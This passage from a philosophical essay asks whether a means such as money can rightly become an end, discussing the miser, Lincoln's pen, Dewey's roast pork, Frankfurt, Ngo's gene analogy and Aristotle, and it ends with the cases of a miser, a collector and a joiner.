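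The philosopher Richard Chappell answers Tucker in the blog post *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016). He thinks why we should care about the pen is a separate question from what sort of care it deserves. Emancipation may well be part of the reason to care, but the pen can still deserve care that doesn't treat it as a tool. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say something similar about the dress. A wish to feel connected with Diana may cause someone to value it, but it doesn't follow that they value it as a means to that feeling.

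In the comments on *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes*, a reader asks how Lincoln's pen differs from an X-ray that shows no broken bone, which a patient also values because of something else. Chappell replies that any equally informative X-ray would do as well, and that nobody minds if the hospital throws the old one away. If vandals destroyed the pen, people would be right to be upset, and another pen would not console them.

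This seems a good answer to the claim that nobody can rightly value the pen for itself, but it doesn't show that the world is better for containing the pen, which is what Kagan suggested. An earlier post, *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), usefully distinguishes valuing a thing as more than a means from acting on its behalf. Parents protect a child for the child's benefit, which is not why anyone protects a pen. The disagreement between Tucker and Kagan hardly matters to a curator deciding whether to keep the pen, since on either view it is reasonable to care about the pen without having a use for it.

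### Could a pile of money qualify?

Money is easier to replace than almost anything else, which seems to count against valuing it as an end but doesn't settle the question. If the miser would happily exchange his coins for others of the same worth, he doesn't care about them as the curator cares about the pen. But a man can love walking for itself without minding which hill he walks on. Matthes, in *Engaging with the Past*, also questions the common assumption that things we value for their history are irreplaceable.

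It would be more revealing to offer the miser a substitute for his money, such as a perfectly reliable promise to pay for whatever he and his family ever need. If he wants his coins as a means, he should be glad to accept. If he refuses, he wants the coins themselves, and we can ask what makes them worth wanting.

An object's history might make it worth valuing for itself, even if it began as a means. A shopkeeper who frames the first banknote she earned may value it for itself, partly because of what banknotes are for and partly because of how she got this one. But only one banknote can be her first, and its history gives her no reason to want a second. Beauty might also make gold coins worth keeping, but it could hardly do the same for a bank balance. Someone who values a pen or a frying pan in this way has a reason to look after the one he has. The miser wants more money, and neither history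 nor beauty explains why £20,000 should be better in itself than £10,000.

Korsgaard's condition is also awkward for the miser. The cook's pan has a place in her kitchen, but coins that the miser will never let anyone spend no longer have a place in buying and selling. If their value depends on their usefulness, he undermines that value by hoarding them.

Tucker's *From an Axiological Standpoint* raises a different difficulty, that only a state of affairs can be a goal. We can aim to talk to Lucy or to learn from her, but we can't aim at Lucy. The miser's end would therefore be having the coins, not the coins themselves. When something is good only on a condition, Tucker prefers to say that the value belongs to a wider state that includes the condition. If a friendship is good only when it makes both friends happy, then the happy friendship is what is good as an end.

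We can apply this to the *Euthydemus*, where Plato has Socrates say that wealth is a good when wisdom guides it. The good would then be wealth that someone is using wisely, so coins in a locked box would not count.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree that a thing can't literally be a goal, but they point out that people respond to valuable things in other ways, such as cherishing and protecting them. This is a fair defence of the dress and the pen. It is a weaker defence of the miser, because he already cherishes and protects his coins and our question was whether they deserve it.

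### Roast pork

So far, everyone in this dispute has accepted that means and ends are different. John Dewey thought philosophers drew the contrast too sharply, because they imagined people settle on their ends first and only then look for means. In 1939 he illustrated the point with Charles Lamb's comic essay on the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside it. The owners burn their fingers on the pigs, put their fingers in their mouths and discover a delicious taste. After that, whenever people want roast pork, they shut pigs in a house and set fire to it.

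Dewey argued that there would be nothing absurd about this if an end had the same value whatever means it required. We find it absurd because we judge an end together with its means, and we give up or change the end when the means require too great a sacrifice.

Dewey is right about how sensible people deliberate. A woman who wants a large house may find that it would take thirty years of night shifts, and decide that she doesn't want it so much. But she can judge that the house isn't worth that much work only because she also cares about other things, such as sleep and seeing her children. The people in Lamb's story still want pork as an end and fire as a means, but they have forgotten that they also want houses. The story is a good argument against pursuing one end as if nothing else mattered, a mistake misers often make, but it doesn't remove the distinction between means and ends.

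### Useful work

In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Frankfurt (2009) begins with the familiar view that a means gets its value from a desirable end outside it. He came to think that ends also get value from means, because we need ends partly to give us something worth doing. Having a final end is therefore itself useful.

Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, explains how Frankfurt developed this idea in a short book. Frankfurt says that if we wanted everything only for the sake of something else, our activity would have no real point and we would tend to lose interest in it. Once we have final ends, working towards them matters to us for its own sake. He claims that useful activity, "precisely because it is useful, necessarily also possesses intrinsic value".

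A man who has spent two years building a boat in his garage may not be pleased if a neighbour offers him a finished one. He wanted a boat, but he also wanted the project of building it. He couldn't have had that project without wanting the boat, because nobody can spend two years building a boat in earnest if he doesn't care whether it floats.

But "necessarily" is too strong. Unblocking a drain is useful, but most people would miss nothing if a machine did it for them. Moran also finds a tension between Frankfurt's two claims. Suppose a man works only to pay the rent, and pays the rent only to have somewhere to live. Frankfurt says that a life made up entirely of such steps would be empty. But if every useful activity has some value of its own, so does each of these steps, and nobody could live the empty life he describes. Moran adds that activities such as parenting and making music are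 never completed, but need not be empty.

The weaker claim that some useful work is worth doing partly for itself survives these objections. It supports the shopkeeper who sells oil to feed her family and enjoys the work. It supports the miser less, because on this claim the value lies in earning the money, not in the money itself, and only as long as the money is for something.

### Genes that nothing can replace

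Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that we can divide goals into means and ends at all, and compares them to genes. A plant's genes for making chlorophyll hardly ever change. They appeared early and many later genes came to depend on them, so it is very hard to replace them without breaking something else. They are not the ends of evolution, even though treating them as ends would lead us to predict, correctly, that other genes will evolve in ways that help to pass them on.

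Ngo thinks human values develop in much the same way. Children start with a few values and find strategies for satisfying them. The strategies become fixed, and people then build further strategies on them. He would therefore ask which of a person's goals have power over the others and which are easy to replace, without assuming that some have a special status as ends. He also welcomes the process, because it can produce goals richer than the ones people started with.

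This is a plausible account of how someone could become devoted to saving without making a mistake at any one moment. By the time she is sixty, a frugal woman may have chosen her house, her friends and her idea of herself to suit her frugality. If she gave it up, much of that would have to change too.

But a goal that is hard to give up can still be a means. The two men who gave their sisters penicillin would still differ no matter how long they had been doing it, because only one of them would stop if he learned the drug was harmful. And explaining how a goal developed doesn't establish whether it is good. Suppose a small charity grows into a large company and acquires new aims at every stage, such as raising its profits and outdoing its rivals. Its founders could explain how each aim grew out of the one before and still wish they had kept it a small charity.

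### Swimming to France

Aristotle's account of means handles these cases better. Saint-Andre points out in *Means and Ends* (2022) that the phrase usually translated as "means" literally denotes "things toward the end". Several scholars have noticed that this can include parts of an end as well as things that bring it about. Saint-Andre's example is a good marriage. Someone who hears about a lifelong partnership of love and respect and asks "what's in it for me?" has misunderstood, because such a partnership is part of a good life, not something that produces one the way an oven produces bread.

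A ferry is a means of getting to France. A woman who wants to swim the Channel also takes every stroke for the sake of her end, but swimming the Channel consists of those strokes. If she only wanted to be in France, she would take the fastest boat. Because she wants to swim there, a boat that picked her up a mile from the beach would ruin the attempt.

This explains why the man in the garage doesn't want his neighbour's boat. Building is a way to get a boat, but it is also part of the life of making things that he wants to lead. The same point distinguishes being hard to replace from being worth keeping. A plant would lose nothing if engineers replaced its chlorophyll with something that did everything chlorophyll does for it, whereas the swimmer would lose what she came for if someone replaced her strokes with a motor.

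A means can also become an end without any confusion. Suppose a man takes up running because his doctor tells him to lose weight. A year later he has lost the weight but still runs, because he now wants an active life with friends. He still knows that running burns fat, but he has acquired a new end, and running is part of it.

Money can occasionally be a part as well. Having savings is much of what a family's financial security consists of, rather than something that causes the security later. But the family wants security for the sake of other things, such as keeping its house and sleeping at night. The security is itself largely a means, so being part of it doesn't make the savings an end. They would lose their point if nobody could ever draw on them.

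### Testing a new end

Before deciding whether a new end is legitimate, we have to find out whether someone really has one. One way is to ask whether she would want the thing even if it led to nothing else. In *Means and Ends*, Gloor (2015) applies this test to biodiversity by imagining a rare rodent species whose survival affects nothing else.

If a person wants the thing for itself, we can tell her how she came to want it and see whether she still does. The woman in the cold house might stop saving half her income if she remembered that she began because, at twenty, she was afraid of being poor, since that danger has passed. But a pianist who remembers that she first practised because her grandmother paid her will probably go on playing.

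The pianist shows that an unimpressive origin doesn't discredit an end. It also doesn't prove much if a desire persists after someone learns how it arose, because a miser could agree with everything Gay and Hartley wrote about association and still love his coins as much as before. The test mainly identifies people whose desire rests on a reason they would no longer accept.

We can also ask whether the new end displaces something the person values more. Nguyen's friends with the Fitbits gave up the opera for their steps. If they would say, on reflection, that art and friendship matter more to them than steps, they chose badly by their own standards. The strength of the desire also matters. A mild love of money did little harm to the man dividing his day between work and free time, but an extreme one ruined him. Mill would also consider harm to other people, which someone might overlook if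 he consulted only his own values.

This test has a weakness, because a man who has neglected his friends for thirty years may no longer miss them, and will then report that money has displaced nothing he cares about. Earlier in *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that to compare two pleasures we should ask people who know both, which excludes a man who has forgotten what it is like to have friends. But if we set aside his opinion for that reason, we no longer rely only on what he values now.

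It therefore also matters whether he can say what is good about the thing. Moran doesn't think this requires a proof. People can explain why they care so much about their work by describing what satisfies them in it and how it fits with their other commitments, and they needn't persuade anyone else to care about it. The pianist could talk about the music for an hour. If someone can say only that he has more money than last year, we have much less reason to think he has found something worth wanting.

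### A miser, a collector and a joiner

Suppose a miser counts his coins in the evening but still pays the roofer. He has no false belief about the coins, so learning how he came to love them would probably change nothing. His love of them displaces little, because he still buys what he needs. If he says that he enjoys their weight and shine and likes putting them in order, he has an inexpensive hobby, and it is hard to see what mistake he is making. On Mill's view, we would have to weigh the pleasure he gets from the coins against the pain he feels when he pays his bills.

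Plutarch's misers, who won't spend their money on themselves, are different. They give up things that almost everyone values more than another coin, and they can't easily say what they have gained in return. Most of them would be glad if somebody gave them a warm cloak, which suggests that they care about comfort even if they deny it.

A collector who wants a gold coin that Croesus issued wouldn't exchange it for a modern bar of the same weight or for a perfect copy, so he doesn't want it for what it can buy. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley denied that people could value a rare stamp for its own sake, because the Post Office could destroy its value by printing a few hundred million more without altering the stamp. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that Beardsley assumes that only a thing's own properties can make it valuable for its own sake, which is the claim they dispute.

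They find it harder to answer Michael Zimmerman, who asks why being rare should make a stamp valuable for itself when being useful for sending letters does not. A coin collector who cares only about rarity may have no good answer. But one who cares about the coin because it is among the earliest made of pure gold, and because someone in Sardis may have carried it to market, can give the sort of answer Kagan gives about the pen. It wouldn't matter if he had started collecting as an investment, though it would matter if he sold the family's house to buy the coin.

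The joiner has the best case for treating a means as an end. He took up the trade at sixteen for the wages, and now he planes the undersides of drawers that no customer will ever look at. He knows how his motive changed and doesn't mind. He can explain what is good about a well-cut joint, and making furniture carefully is part of the life he wants as well as a way of earning a living. Like the honest shopkeeper, he is also better at his job because he loves it for itself, and his chairs last longer.

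Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt's warning that societies of craftsmen may come to do everything for the sake of usefulness in general. Arendt wrote that "Utility established as meaning generates meaninglessness." A joiner who cared only about usefulness could say that a bench is for making chairs and that chairs are for people who make benches, and never mention anything worth having. A joiner who cares about the chair in front of him and the person who will sit on it avoids this problem. He is more likely to make the opposite mistake, such as spending six months sanding a set of chairs while the customer who ordered them has nothing to sit on.
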